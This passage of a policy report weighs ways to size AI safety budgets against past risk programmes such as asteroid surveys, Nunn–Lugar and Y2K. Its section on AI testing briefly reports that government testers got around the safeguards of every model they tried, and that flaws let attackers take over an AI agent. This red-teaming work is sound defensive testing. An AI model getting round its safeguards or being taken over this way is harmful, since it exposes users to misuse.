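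Putting a finite value on the possible loss answers much of this objection. At $10 million each, the lives of 330 million Americans are worth $3.3 quadrillion. Avoiding a one-in-10-billion chance of losing them all is therefore worth $330,000, and the $10 trillion deflection pays for itself only if it removes a risk of at least 0.3%. The objection has little force against an ordinary cost-benefit test that counts only people now alive, but it applies fully to longtermist calculations that add trillions of future people.

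Another response is to ignore any chance below some threshold. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon proposed one in 10,000, roughly a healthy middle-aged man's chance of dying within a day, which such men don't worry about. But the result depends on how an official divides up the danger. A flood with a one-in-20,000 chance each year falls below Buffon's threshold, but its chance over a century is about 0.5%, well above it. Applied year by year, his rule would rule out the stricter Dutch dike standards. Weitzman thought such cut-offs arbitrary and argued that setting a small, imprecise probability to exactly zero is a poor way to deal with the imprecision.

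People also call some risks negligible when they are not. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "extremely unlikely" for anything with a chance below 5%. Quiggin (2018), in *why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, points out that this range includes most of the risks people insure against, such as car crashes and dying in a given year. The median answer in the survey of AI researchers was 5%, at the top of that range, and a household would not ignore a 5% chance of its house burning down.

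The harder version of the objection concerns the effect of the money. CAISI breaks even if it saves one expected life a year, which cuts each American's risk by one in 330 million, a chance as tiny as those in the mugger's offer. People accept a crash barrier that saves one life a year, though it lowers the average American's risk by the same amount, because engineers have records of what cars do when they hit barriers. Without such evidence, a testing office might have the same small chance of increasing risk, by wrongly declaring a dangerous product safe. A finance ministry can reasonably ask for evidence on the steps it can observe, such as whether testers find serious faults and whether companies then fix them.

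## How to use other budgets as a yardstick

Officials and the people who lobby them often borrow a figure from another budget, because a finance ministry with a few weeks to settle on an amount will not compare every combination of dangers. They may ask for a fixed share of research money, set out options at several prices, or add up the cost of a list of purchases.

### A fixed share of research money

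The best-known example of setting aside part of a research budget to study a technology's risks comes from the Human Genome Project, which set out to read the whole human genetic sequence. James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure, ran the US National Institutes of Health's part of the project. Answering a reporter at a press conference in 1988, he announced on his own authority that 3% to 5% of the budget would go to research on the ethical, legal and social implications of genetics. He worried that genetic tests would reveal people's future illnesses before society had rules for using the results, but he did not base the percentages on an estimate of the likely harm.

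The Human Genome Project's bioethics programme started "almost as an afterthought", in the words of its later director Jean McEwen (NHGRI, 2014). The National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy, which shared the project, each gave the programme 3% to 5% of their annual project budgets. That made it the largest bioethics programme in the world at the time, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Ethical, Legal, and Social Issues*. In 1993 Congress set a legal minimum of 5% for the institutes' share. The minimum lapses for a year if the director certifies to Congress that too few proposals qualify, according to the text reproduced by FindLaw.

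That minimum outlived the project, which finished in 2003. The institute's budget has been about $660 million a year recently, so 5% is about $33 million. The best argument for a share is that it lasts. Nobody has to win the money again each year, and removing the share would take a change in the law, which its opponents would notice.

The research has had less effect on policy. The Stanford geneticist Paul Billings thought the programme had failed to create a "regulatory arena", Benowitz reports in *Scientists Struggling With Concerns Raised By Genome Project Progress*. Congress did not ban health insurers and employers from discriminating on genetic grounds until 2008. Dolan, Lee and Cho ask whether a set-aside from the genome institute's own budget can support science policy in the public interest. Their doubt is reasonable, because the institute that pays for the criticism also promotes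 the science.

The United States set no such minimum for nanotechnology. Its National Nanotechnology Initiative coordinates federal research on materials built at the scale of billionths of a metre, some of which might harm the lungs or build up in the environment. In 2005 the campaign group Environmental Defense called for at least $100 million a year of research on these risks, nearly a tenth of the programme's budget. For 2006 the initiative reported spending $37.7 million on them, or about 3%. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, checked the 119 projects behind that figure and found that 22 were not mainly about risk. Many of those were about using nanotechnology to detect or clean up pollution.

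Later figures were higher. The National Nanotechnology Initiative's *Funding*, a page on the 2010 budget, gives over $350 million for environmental, health and safety research since 2005, out of almost $12 billion for the whole programme since 2001. The Initiative's *NNI Budget* gives totals of nearly $650 million and almost $18 billion by the 2013 budget. About 5% of the money added between the two budgets went to safety, though all four figures are rounded and the agencies themselves decided which spending to label as safety research. Congress never settled the matter in law. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* reports that members introduced bills to amend the programme's 2003 act in three Congresses and that none passed.

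The figure for AI is much larger. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. The paper came out a week before the British government's AI Safety Summit (Insurance Journal, 2023), and *Science* published it in May 2024. It estimates that only 1% to 3% of AI publications are about safety, but gives no calculation for the one-third figure. That figure may be a compromise, since The Logic reports that Bengio and Hinton had earlier argued for a ratio as high as one to one.

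Public budgets set since then have stayed below a third. The next table applies both rules to three of them.

| AI budget | Total | Given to the safety body | 5% rule | One-third rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI plan, four years from 2026–27 | £2bn | £240m (12%) | £100m | £667m |
| Canada's 2024 federal budget | C$2.4bn | C$50m (2%) | C$120m | C$800m |
| NIST's AI research, fiscal 2026 | $55m | Up to $10m (18%) | $2.8m | $18.3m |

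NIST comes closest to a third because it spends so little on AI altogether, yet its testing office has about an eighth of AISI's yearly budget. Cutting the rest of NIST's AI research would improve the American ratio further without making anyone safer.

### What a share leaves out

The cost of developing a technology is a poor guide to how much harm it can do. In 2017 Canadian researchers announced that they had rebuilt horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, from DNA fragments ordered by post. The work cost about $100,000. A risk budget set at a third of that would be about $33,000, while the United States spends $980 million a year on the stockpile that holds its smallpox vaccine.

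A safety budget set as a share of other spending also rises and falls with that spending. The White House requested $1.6 billion for nanotechnology in 2010 and over $2.2 billion for fiscal 2025, according to Bergeson and Hutton's *NNCO Releases NNI Supplement to President Biden's 2025 Budget*. A 5% rule would have raised safety research from $80 million to more than $110 million whether or not the materials had become more dangerous. If investors lost interest in AI, a one-third rule would cut safety research while the most capable models were still in use.

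Relabelling is harder to prevent. A company that must spend a third of its research budget on safety can comply by hiring more safety researchers or by calling more of its existing work safety. Much AI work could fairly go under either heading, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. In the nanotechnology audit, auditors found the problem in a list of 119 projects, all paid for by government agencies. Inspecting a private laboratory would take staff, legal access and an agreed definition of safety research.

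A commitment set as a share of another budget can shrink unnoticed if nobody checks it. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured up to then, spread over four years, to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It disbanded the team responsible in May 2024. Fortune reported, from unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything close to the promised amount. The pledge was also shrinking relative to OpenAI's resources, because the 20% covered only computing power secured by July 2023 and the company kept buying chips.

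A California bill, State Senator Josh Becker's Frontier AI Safety Act, would require major developers to devote a percentage of their research to safety, publish the amounts and submit to independent verification, according to KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* (2026). KALW did not give the percentage. The disclosure may be more useful than the percentage, because legislators would finally see what companies spend.

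Other proposals set the share in computing power, which is easier to measure than research. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that the government require companies to use some percentage of their computing power for outside customers and some for safety research, leaving the rest for making models more capable. The customer minimum matters because extra safety work delays dangerous abilities only if it displaces capability research rather than service to customers.

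*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that starts with 50% of its computing power in capability research, 5% in safety and 45% serving customers. In a scenario with a 75% chance that people lose control of AI, moving customers' computing power to safety, most heavily at the start, cuts the chance to 51%. Early safety research helps more because the knowledge it produces protects against everything that follows. The 51% isn't a forecast, because the 75% starting figure comes from judgement.

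Gan's result on fixed rules is more useful to a legislator. In the model, committing to a constant share before anyone knows which safety methods work has little downside, unless the safety work also makes AI more capable. Real safety research often does, and then the regulator learns only later how much a given share costs.

IFP, a Washington think tank, would not reserve a standing share. It proposes setting thresholds for risky kinds of automated AI research and moving resources towards safety, or towards putting existing AI to use, only after a company crosses one. This ties the money to the danger, but it works only if someone measures the danger in time. A fixed share needs no such measurement, so it is a sensible minimum, though not a maximum, for a legislature that distrusts its own forecasts.

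### Options at several prices

In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of the near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across by 2020. It provided almost no extra money, and in 2009 NASA was spending about $4 million a year on the search. In 2010 the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, published *Defending Planet Earth*. The report described what NASA could do with about $10 million, $50 million or $250 million a year, rather than recommending a single budget.

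The last two columns of the table add a break-even test. The report put the average toll from impacts at 91 deaths a year worldwide, nearly all from very rare, very large events. About four of those deaths would be American. At $10 million per death avoided and a 3% discount rate, permanently removing the danger would be worth about $1.25 billion to Americans and $30 billion to the world as a whole. The calculation assumes each budget runs for ten years.

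| Budget per year | What it would buy | Share of danger it must remove, counting Americans only | Counting everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10m | Existing telescope surveys, radar tracking and some research, but not the survey Congress ordered | 7% | 0.3% |
| $50m | Also the use of a large new ground telescope, which could finish the survey by about 2030 | 34% | 1.4% |
| $250m | Also a space telescope to finish sooner, and a test of deflecting an asteroid | Over 100% | 7% |

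The report is a good model for other risk budgets because a legislator can see what each step up in spending would add. It also made clear that the cheapest option, $10 million, would miss the 2020 target Congress had set, so nobody could choose it and claim to be meeting that target. Scientists described the options and left Congress to decide how much protection the country wanted. The break-even columns show that this decision depends on whether Americans should pay to protect foreigners, because the top option would not break even on American lives alone, even if it worked perfectly.

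NASA's spending on asteroids reached $40 million in fiscal 2014, and the White House asked for about $250 million for fiscal 2024, mostly for a space telescope. In September 2022 a NASA spacecraft struck a small asteroid and changed its orbit. The government therefore bought most of the top option, about a decade late. The report probably explains only part of the increase, because an asteroid exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in February 2013 and injured about 1,500 people.

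Congress could set CAISI's budget the same way. Within a few weeks, NIST could set out which models the centre would test at $10 million, $28 million and $100 million a year, how thoroughly it would test them, and which dangers it would not examine. Congress could then choose between the options without anyone having to know exactly how much the centre needs.

### Costed shopping lists

After Covid, several groups estimated the cost of preparing for the next pandemic. The White House's *American Pandemic Preparedness*, published in September 2021, put it at $65.3 billion over seven to ten years, including $24.2 billion for vaccines, $11.8 billion for treatments and $5 billion for tests. The aim was to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat and enough for every American within 130 days.

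The plan was a bargain by the usual comparison of costs and benefits. Spread over ten years, it costs about $6.5 billion a year. If a pandemic like Covid happens once a century and does as much damage as Cutler and Summers estimated, the plan would break even by preventing one in 25 such pandemics or by cutting the damage from each by 4%.

The administration asked Congress to include a first instalment of $15 billion in a large social spending bill. The House version had about $10 billion for preparedness and public health, but the Senate never passed the bill. In 2022 the White House requested $88.2 billion over five years, the biodefence plan that Shulman and Thornley used in their package. Congress didn't provide that money either.

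The G20 group of large economies commissioned its own estimate from a panel that Summers co-chaired. In June 2021 the panel asked governments for an extra $15 billion a year in international funding for at least five years, including $10 billion a year through a new global fund. In a 2022 paper, the economists Rachel Glennerster, Christopher Snyder and Brandon Joel Tan estimated the cost of vaccine factories alone. They calculated that $60 billion at the start and $5 billion a year afterwards would keep enough capacity to vaccinate 70% of the world's population within six months of a new virus appearing. They found that the expected benefits exceeded the cost by hundreds of billions of dollars.

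| List | Asked | Provided |
|---|---|---|
| White House plan, 2021 | $65.3bn over seven to ten years | No dedicated funding; in 2023 the administration moved $5bn of Covid money to new vaccines and treatments |
| G20 panel, 2021 | $75bn over five years | A Pandemic Fund at the World Bank, with roughly $3bn pledged by the end of 2024 |
| Glennerster, Snyder and Tan, 2022 | $60bn, then $5bn a year | No global programme; the EU pays about €160m a year to reserve capacity for up to 325m doses a year |

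The Pandemic Fund's pledges are about 4% of what the panel wanted. The EU's reserve could make about 160 million doses in six months, while vaccinating 70% of the world with two doses each would take about 11 billion. The comparison slightly understates what governments spent, because they also paid for some preparedness through their ordinary health budgets. The three lists also overlap, since all include vaccine capacity, so adding them together would exaggerate the shortfall.

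Even when a costed list shows that a sum is worth spending, the government may not approve it. Opponents can easily attack the total, and the list rarely shows which item to buy first if only a tenth of the money arrives. The White House plan also had to compete with everything else in the social spending bill, after Congress had already approved about $4.6 trillion for Covid relief. A rule reserving 1% of that relief for the next pandemic would have set aside $46 billion, about 70% of the plan's cost, without a separate vote.

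## What past spending on risk has bought and how fast budgets can grow

Jones's model, the break-even tests and the costed spending lists all depend on an estimate of how much each extra dollar reduces risk. Nobody has measured this for AI, but governments have spent billions of dollars on other dangers and sometimes counted the results. Each programme can be judged by what it cost, what it achieved, and how much of that would have happened without the money.

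### Finding and deflecting asteroids

In 1998 NASA set out to find more than 90% of near-Earth objects wider than one kilometre by the end of 2008 (SpaceRef, 2003). It reached that goal around 2011. An internal audit, *NASA’s Efforts to Identify Near-Earth Objects and Mitigate Hazards* (NASA Office of Inspector General, 2014), estimated that about 95% had been found by then and that total spending since 1998 was about $100 million. Survey teams funded by NASA supplied about 73% of the world's recorded observations, so most of the credit belongs to the programme.

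The auditors also reproduced NASA's estimate that an object this large hits the Earth about once in a million years, or a chance of about one in 10,000 per century. If an impact would kill 2 billion people, the expected toll is 200,000 deaths a century. If the survey gives decades of warning of 95% of such impacts, and a mission to deflect the asteroid then works half the time, the survey saves an expected 95,000 lives at about $1,050 each, not counting the cost of the mission. The 2 billion and the one-half are guesses, but even a cost per life a thousand times higher would be only about a tenth of the VSL. Chevalier's figure was higher mainly because she counted only Americans and assumed a much larger cost.

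The survey also offers a rare measurement of effectiveness. In Jones's curve, each equal sum of money removes the same fraction of whatever removable risk remains. On that pattern, finding 95% of the large objects for $100 million means that roughly every $23 million halved the number still unknown. (Astronomers knew some of them before 1998, so the true cost was somewhat higher.)

Smaller objects have cost far more to find. NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025) reports that NASA had found about 45% of those at least 140 metres across by April 2025, up from 24% in September 2014. The 2014 audit had put the share at about 10%, and a NASA manager quoted in *NASA Needs More Money to Hunt Killer Space Rocks, Report Says* had earlier put it at 15%. The percentage depends on an estimate of how many objects exist, so it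 changes whenever astronomers revise that estimate.

NASA's observation budget was $40 million in 2014 and $41 million in 2025. If it stayed near that level between those years, NASA spent about $430 million to cut the unknown share of 140-metre objects from 76% to 55%. At that rate, halving the unknown share costs about $900 million, roughly 40 times as much as for the large objects. The benefit is also smaller, because a 140-metre object would devastate a region, not the whole world. NASA is now building a $1.6 billion space telescope that should bring the share found to 90% within 10 to 12 years of operation.

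Jones's baseline assumes that halving the removable risk from AI would cost a year's GDP, about $31 trillion. That is more than a million times the cost of halving the number of unknown large asteroids. AI safety is surely the harder problem, because astronomers know the physical laws that govern asteroids and can measure their progress by counting the asteroids they find. But the historical record doesn't show whether it is a million times harder.

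NASA's 2022 deflection test, known as DART, cost about $325 million. The spacecraft shortened the time its target took to orbit a larger asteroid by about 33 minutes, far more than the 73 seconds NASA had set as the minimum for success. The asteroid was never a danger to the Earth, so the test removed no risk directly, but it showed that a deflection mission could work if astronomers found a dangerous object in time. The target was only about 160 metres wide. A one-kilometre asteroid of the same density has about 240 times the mass, so the same spacecraft would change its speed by only about 1/240 as much.

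### Dismantling Soviet weapons

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, its nuclear weapons were spread over four countries that could barely afford to guard them. That November, Congress passed an amendment by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar that paid for securing and dismantling them. The yearly cost grew from $400 million in the defence budget to more than $1 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance* (2012). The White House requested about $880 million for fiscal 2013, including $519.1 million for the Defense Department's share. At $400 million to $500 million a year, that share would have cost roughly $10 billion over 22 years.

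The programme kept unusually clear records of its results. The next table combines a count from Carnegie Endowment (2005) with the final count in the *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013) from DTRA, the Pentagon agency that ran the programme.

| Item | Stock around 1994 | Removed by August 2005 | Removed by May 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads | 13,300 | 6,760 | 7,616 |
| Silos for long-range missiles | 831 | 483 | 498 |
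| Long-range land-based missiles | 1,473 | 587 | 926 |
| Mobile missile launchers | 442 | 32 | 197 |
| Bombers | 233 | 150 | 155 |
| Missile submarines | 48 | 28 | 33 |

By August 2005 the programme had removed 89% of the warheads and 97% of the silos in its final count. Later money went increasingly to other work, including the destruction of more than 4,100 tonnes of chemical weapons agent by 2013. Dividing $10 billion by 7,616 warheads gives about $1.3 million each, but this overstates the cost of removing a warhead because the same money also paid for the programme's other results.

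It is harder to say how much credit the programme deserves. "Deactivated" means that crews took a warhead off its missile or bomber, but they may not have destroyed it. Russia would also have retired many weapons anyway, because it had signed an arms treaty with the United States that required large cuts and it could not afford to maintain its whole arsenal. The case for crediting the programme is strongest in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus, which together gave up about 3,400 long-range warheads. All three needed money and technical help to give them up, and a delay could have left the world with three more nuclear powers.

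A smaller arsenal also doesn't necessarily mean a smaller chance of nuclear war or theft, which nobody has measured. Break-even analysis helps a little. If a nuclear explosion in a large city would cost $5 trillion, the $10 billion was well spent if it lowered the chance of one over the whole period by at least 0.2 percentage points. A reduction that large seems quite likely for a programme that locked up weapons and took thousands out of service, but this is still a judgement.

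### Repairing computers for the year 2000

Many old computer programs stored years as two digits, so in 2000 they might read "00" as 1900. Governments and companies spent the late 1990s checking and replacing them. The United States spent about $100 billion, of which the federal government spent $8.5 billion, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000). On 1 January 2000 very little went wrong. Some credit card companies billed customers twice, some Medicare payments arrived late and a spy satellite system worked less well for a while.

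The senators concluded that the spending was justified. Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, argued that most of it was wasted and that organisations should have repaired most systems only when they failed. His main evidence was that countries and businesses that had done little also had few problems. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and critics expected trouble there. Many small American firms and schools had also done little work, but they opened normally in January 2000. Quiggin had been a public sceptic before then, so the outcome suited him, but the comparison is a good one.

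Martyn Thomas, who ran the consulting firm Deloitte's international work on Y2K, had the opposite interest. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) lists faults that companies had found in testing. In 1997 Chrysler set the clocks at one of its car plants forward to the last day of 1999, and the security system would not let anyone in or out. In an article reprinted by Gulf Times, Thomas also described a medical screening test that worked for a decade and then wrongly told some high-risk women that they needed no further testing.

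These examples prove that the fault was real, but not that every check was worth its cost. When the food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers, 83 used dates and about three of those had a fault. In late 1998, experts expected 2% to 3% of the chips built into equipment to fail. The senators reported that tests in the last months of 1999 lowered the estimate to 0.001%, but by then companies had already spent most of the money. Thomas himself says some suppliers made customers replace equipment that the suppliers knew had never contained a clock.

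The senators thought the other countries in the comparison had made more repairs in the last two months than outsiders realised, and had saved time by copying what the early starters learned. Many turned their computers' clocks back. If that is right, the early spending helped people abroad, and the American total isn't a fair measure of what a country needed to spend. It would also mean that a cheap late effort worked. Repairing old payroll and banking systems was probably worth the money, but checking every lift and fax machine probably was not.

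Nobody settled how much of the Y2K spending was wasted. The research firm International Data Corporation put worldwide overspending at $70 billion, according to Barton, but the head of New Zealand's official commission replied that the firm had drawn its conclusion from countries that depended less on computers. A congressional panel decided the federal money was well spent because companies had spent heavily too, and it did not plan to look for waste, according to Computerworld's *Congress* (2000). Quiggin found no serious evaluation anywhere. He thought officials' incentives explained the spending, since an official who recommended waiting would be blamed for any failure, while one who recommended full repairs could always say the repairs had worked.

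### Biodefence and the Covid vaccines

Congress created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) in 2006 to pay companies to develop emergency vaccines and drugs, which have few ordinary customers. In 2016 it gave the American company Moderna an award for a vaccine against Zika, a virus spread by mosquitoes. The vaccine used messenger RNA (mRNA), which causes the body's cells to make a harmless piece of the virus. Moderna later used the same method for its Covid vaccine, BARDA's best-known success.

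Lalani, Nagar and colleagues (2023) found in *US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines* that the US government invested $337 million in these vaccines from 1985 to 2019. Of this, $148 million came from BARDA, $116 million from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and $72 million from the Defense Department. From 2020 to March 2022 the government spent about another $31.6 billion, of which $29.2 billion paid for doses. The paper cites an estimate that Covid vaccines of all kinds prevented 20 million deaths worldwide in their first year of use, including 1.1 million in the United States.

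The 1.1 million comes to about 3,000 American lives a day, or $30 billion a day at $10 million per life. The $337 million therefore paid for itself if it brought the vaccines forward by 16 minutes. Most people who died of Covid were old, so counting years of life instead of lives would give a smaller benefit, but even if the benefit were a tenth as large, the break-even would be about three hours.

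This calculation makes the programme look better than it was, for two reasons. First, other governments share the credit. The Canadian government funded much of the work on the tiny fat particles that carry the mRNA, and BioNTech, which developed the other main mRNA vaccine with Pfizer, had German government money, as the Petrie-Flom Center notes. Second, the total leaves out $5.9 billion of NIH grants that Lalani and colleagues found had gone to the scientists involved but were only indirectly related to the vaccines.

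The other problem is hindsight. When BARDA chose the Zika project, nobody knew which of its bets would matter. A fair test compares the benefit with the cost of all of BARDA's bets, including treatments for anthrax and other threats that the country has not had to use widely. BARDA probably spent more than $10 billion in the years before Covid. At $10 million a life, that spending breaks even if BARDA can take credit for about 1,000 of the 1.1 million lives, so it still looks like a good investment. But not every bet worked. BARDA also paid for a factory in Baltimore to stand ready for a pandemic, and in 2021 workers there spoiled up to 15 million doses of another company's vaccine.

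### What testing AI has produced

The AI testing offices have a short record, which mostly covers the work they have done. By December 2025 AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models and found ways around the safeguards of every model it tried to break. In one comparison, it needed about ten minutes to get past a model's protections against biological misuse and more than seven hours for a model released six months later. In 2025 CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. An attacker who combined them with another technique could have taken control of the agent about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

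Nobody has counted any harms that this work prevented. To estimate the harm prevented by finding a flaw, an evaluator would need to know whether the company would have found the flaw itself, whether an attacker would have found it before the company did, and how much damage the attacker could have done. The rise from ten minutes to seven hours is the closest thing to a measured gain, but the companies made the improvement, and outsiders can't tell how much of it resulted from AISI's reports. The attack on Hugging Face happened while OpenAI had agreements with both offices, but it doesn't show whether their work prevents harm, because neither office controls how a company contains its own models.

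Better records would cost little. For each serious flaw, an office could note when it told the company, whether the company already knew, how long the repair took and whether the flaw came back in the next version. An office that can't examine every new version in depth could also pick by lottery which ones get longer tests, then compare how many serious flaws users and outside researchers report in each group after release. That would provide the comparison that was missing after the Year 2000 repairs.

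### When money grows faster than management

Absorptive capacity is how much extra money a field can spend well in a year. NASA's asteroid programme is a small example of a budget outgrowing it. The budget grew tenfold in the five years to 2014, while one official at headquarters ran the whole programme with no staff of his own. In 2013 he oversaw 64 grants, contracts and other awards, up from fewer than 20. He reviewed the proposals, recommended the winners and monitored their work, and he told auditors that nobody had ever overruled his recommendations.

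The auditors found weak oversight but no fraud. The programme gave one telescope project a five-year, $6.5 million grant after the project's ability to find asteroids had declined steeply. Managers also couldn't say how much money they needed to meet the target Congress had set. The money still bought results, as the rising share of asteroids found shows, but probably fewer than it could have. In May 2025, more than ten years later, the office still had only one full-time civil servant, helped by a contractor and several part-time staff, even though it had taken on more duties.

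The largest test of rapid budget growth was at the NIH, which funds most of America's public medical research. Congress doubled its budget in five years, from about $13.6 billion in fiscal 1998 to about $27.1 billion in 2003, and then let it grow more slowly than prices. During the doubling, roughly three in ten applications for research grants succeeded. By 2006 only about two in ten did, and by 2013 about one in six. Universities had put up buildings and hired scientists expecting more growth, so the number of applications kept rising after the money levelled off.

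A simple model shows why grant success rates can fall even without a budget cut. Suppose an agency starts with $100 million a year, all of it spent on four-year grants paid in equal annual installments. While the budget is steady, $75 million a year goes to grants from earlier years and $25 million to new ones. The budget then doubles over five years, growing by about 15% a year, and stays flat in the sixth.

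| Year | Budget | Owed to earlier grants | Left for new grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100m | $75m | $25m |
| 1 | $115m | $75m | $40m |
| 2 | $132m | $90m | $42m |
| 3 | $152m | $107m | $45m |
| 4 | $174m | $127m | $48m |
| 5 | $200m | $134m | $66m |
| 6 | $200m | $158m | $42m |

New grants fall by 36% in the sixth year. If the agency had been funding 30% of applications and the number of applicants stayed the same, it would now fund 19%. That is close to what happened at the NIH, though the match is partly coincidence, since the NIH's budget rose slightly after 2003 and its applicants multiplied. Had the agency doubled its budget over ten years, new grants would have fallen by about 22% in the first flat year. Slower growth makes the drop smaller but doesn't prevent it, so it helps an agency to know a few years ahead when growth will end.

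### Staffing the AI offices

CAISI is limited most by its ability to recruit specialist staff. In July 2026 Kratsios told the House science committee that the experts it needs could easily earn more in the private sector, FedScoop reported. He wanted an organisation that could recruit talented people for "tours of duty" in government before they return to industry. Most American civil servants can't earn more than about $200,000 a year, while leading AI companies have advertised research jobs at more than $300,000 plus shares. Britain pays its specialists above the normal civil service scale, and AISI has advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000.

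If a specialist costs CAISI $350,000 a year, including benefits, office space and computing, its $10 million pays for at most about 29 people. The $28 million in the president's request would pay for 80, and $100 million would pay for 286. To go from 29 to 286 in a year, the centre would have to hire about five specialists a week. AISI's growth is a rough guide to what is possible. It started in 2023 and had more than 100 technical staff by 2025, a net gain of perhaps 50 a year, with higher pay than CAISI can offer and strong support from ministers.

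Tours of duty make recruitment easier, but people leave sooner. If the average stay is two years, an office of 80 has to hire 40 people a year to keep its size, and an office of 286 has to hire 143. Such offices also lose people at about the time they have learned how to test the newest models.

An office can spend faster by buying computing power or giving grants to outside researchers. AISI helped set up a fund of about £15 million for alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. Grants reduce the number of people AISI has to recruit itself, but the universities that win them have to find similar people. Neither AISI nor CAISI regularly publishes its vacancies, departures and unspent money, so outsiders can't say how close either is to its limit. Even with those figures, an underspend could mean either that the office had run out of good candidates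 or that a stopgap spending law had kept managers from hiring until half the year was over.

### The first year's sum and the growth rate

A plan to expand a budget sets a first-year amount and a growth rate for the years after. The table shows how many years an office would need to reach $100 million a year, the figure Obernolte gave for CAISI.

| First year's budget | Growing 25% a year | Growing 50% a year | Doubling every year |
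|---|---|---|---|
| $10m | 10.3 years | 5.7 years | 3.3 years |
| $28m | 5.7 years | 3.1 years | 1.8 years |
| $50m | 3.1 years | 1.7 years | 1 year |

A budget that starts at $28 million and grows 25% a year reaches $100 million in about the same time as one that starts at $10 million and grows 50% a year, and it is much easier to manage. A government that starts too low must later choose between reaching its target late and growing so fast that the work suffers. If a quarter of the staff leave each year and the office grows by 50%, half of the staff at the end of the year have been there for less than 12 months. If the office doubles, the share is about 63%, and the experienced minority spend much of their time training the rest.

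Growth rates also limit the largest proposals. A budget that started at CAISI's $10 million and doubled every year would take about 15 years to reach Jones's $310 billion, and the decade in which he would spend it would be over by then. It would pass $1 billion a year, the sum Shulman and Thornley allowed for AI research, in a little under seven years. Money already in companies and universities could shorten both periods, but those organisations would hire from the same small group of specialists.

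Some warning signs appear early enough for a government to act on them:

- The office leaves a large part of its budget unspent, or hurries to spend it in the last weeks of the year.
- The number of grants per manager climbs, as it did at NASA, and projects keep their funding after their results decline.
- Pay rises quickly while the number of tests or studies doesn't, which suggests that the extra money is bidding for people who already work in the field.
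- Suppliers start selling things the buyer doesn't need, as they did before 2000.
- Reviewers report that the weakest projects they fund are getting worse each year.
- Grant holders hire permanent staff and build laboratories that only further growth could pay for.

If one of these appears, the government can keep the budget flat for a year while managers catch up. Cutting it back to its original level would usually be a mistake, because trained people leave quickly and the office then has to recruit again from a smaller base.

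## What large science programmes cost against their first estimates

Large public programmes often cost far more than their sponsors first estimate, which can reverse the result of a cost-benefit test. On Shulman and Thornley's own cautious assumptions, their package would no longer pay for itself if it cost about 62% more than they expected. Some of the best records of such overruns come from science programmes. Most of these programmes were not meant to reduce risks, but their sponsors, like anyone estimating the cost of a pandemic defence, had to name a figure before they knew how to do the work.

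### Five programmes

A cost overrun is the final cost minus the estimate made at the decision to build, adjusted for inflation and given as a percentage of that estimate. The table follows this definition as closely as the records allow.

| Programme | Estimate | Final cost | Prices | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project (atomic bomb) | $148m, for 1942–44 | $2.2bn by 1946 | Money of the day | About 15 times as much |
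| Apollo (Moon landings) | $20bn, 1961 | $25.8bn by 1973 | Money of the day | 29% more |
| Superconducting Super Collider (particle accelerator) | $5.3bn, 1987 | Over $11bn forecast in 1993, when Congress cancelled it | Money of the day | At least 108% more |
| James Webb Space Telescope | Nearly $5bn, 2008 | $9.7bn, 2021 | Money of the day | 95% more |
| Human Genome Project | $3bn over 15 years, 1988 | $2.7bn by 2003 | 1991 dollars for the final cost | 10% less |

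"Money of the day" means the dollars the government paid or expected to pay, not adjusted for inflation. The collider and telescope estimates already included the inflation their sponsors expected, so rising prices explain little of those two overruns.

Measured cost growth depends on which starting estimate is used. The telescope's price was $500 million when it was only an idea, according to Science News' *Star Cents*. The cost rose about nineteenfold from that figure, but nobody had designed the telescope yet and Congress had not agreed to build it. The collider's first official estimate was $5.3 billion, but it often appears as $4.4 billion, the same estimate in 1988 dollars. Comparing $4.4 billion with $11 billion gives growth of 150%, while a comparison on the same price basis gives 108%.

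### The bomb and the Moon landings

The Manhattan Project's managers estimated its cost at $148 million before anyone knew how to make enough material for a bomb. The project built full-scale plants for both candidate fuels, enriched uranium at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and plutonium at Hanford in Washington state. Building both was a sensible way to save time in wartime, and a government that needed a vaccine urgently would do the same. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* puts the final cost at $2.2 billion, or about $22 billion in 2008 dollars. Comparing the two figures is slightly unfair, since the estimate covered three years and the project ran for five. Secrecy also removed the usual check on spending. The Secretary of War discouraged questions from members of Congress, and in February 1944 congressional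 leaders gave the War Department what amounted to a blank cheque.

Apollo's 29% overrun is low for something nobody had done before, largely because James Webb, who ran NASA at the time, raised his staff's estimate. Accounts of the exact figures differ. According to a NASA symposium paper quoted in The Strategist, the agency's estimators arrived at about $7 billion, managers padded this to between $10 billion and $12 billion, and Webb raised it to $20 billion within hours. In Piers Bizony's version, retold in *Costs of Apollo and the Shuttle Program*, Webb complained that his staff had assumed "everything's going to work every time", got a revised estimate of $13 billion, and told Congress that the programme would cost upwards of $20 billion. He called the difference an "administrator's discount". He based the increase on judgement rather than a statistical method. Measured against the managers'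 padded estimate in the first account, Apollo's overrun would have been 115% to 158%.

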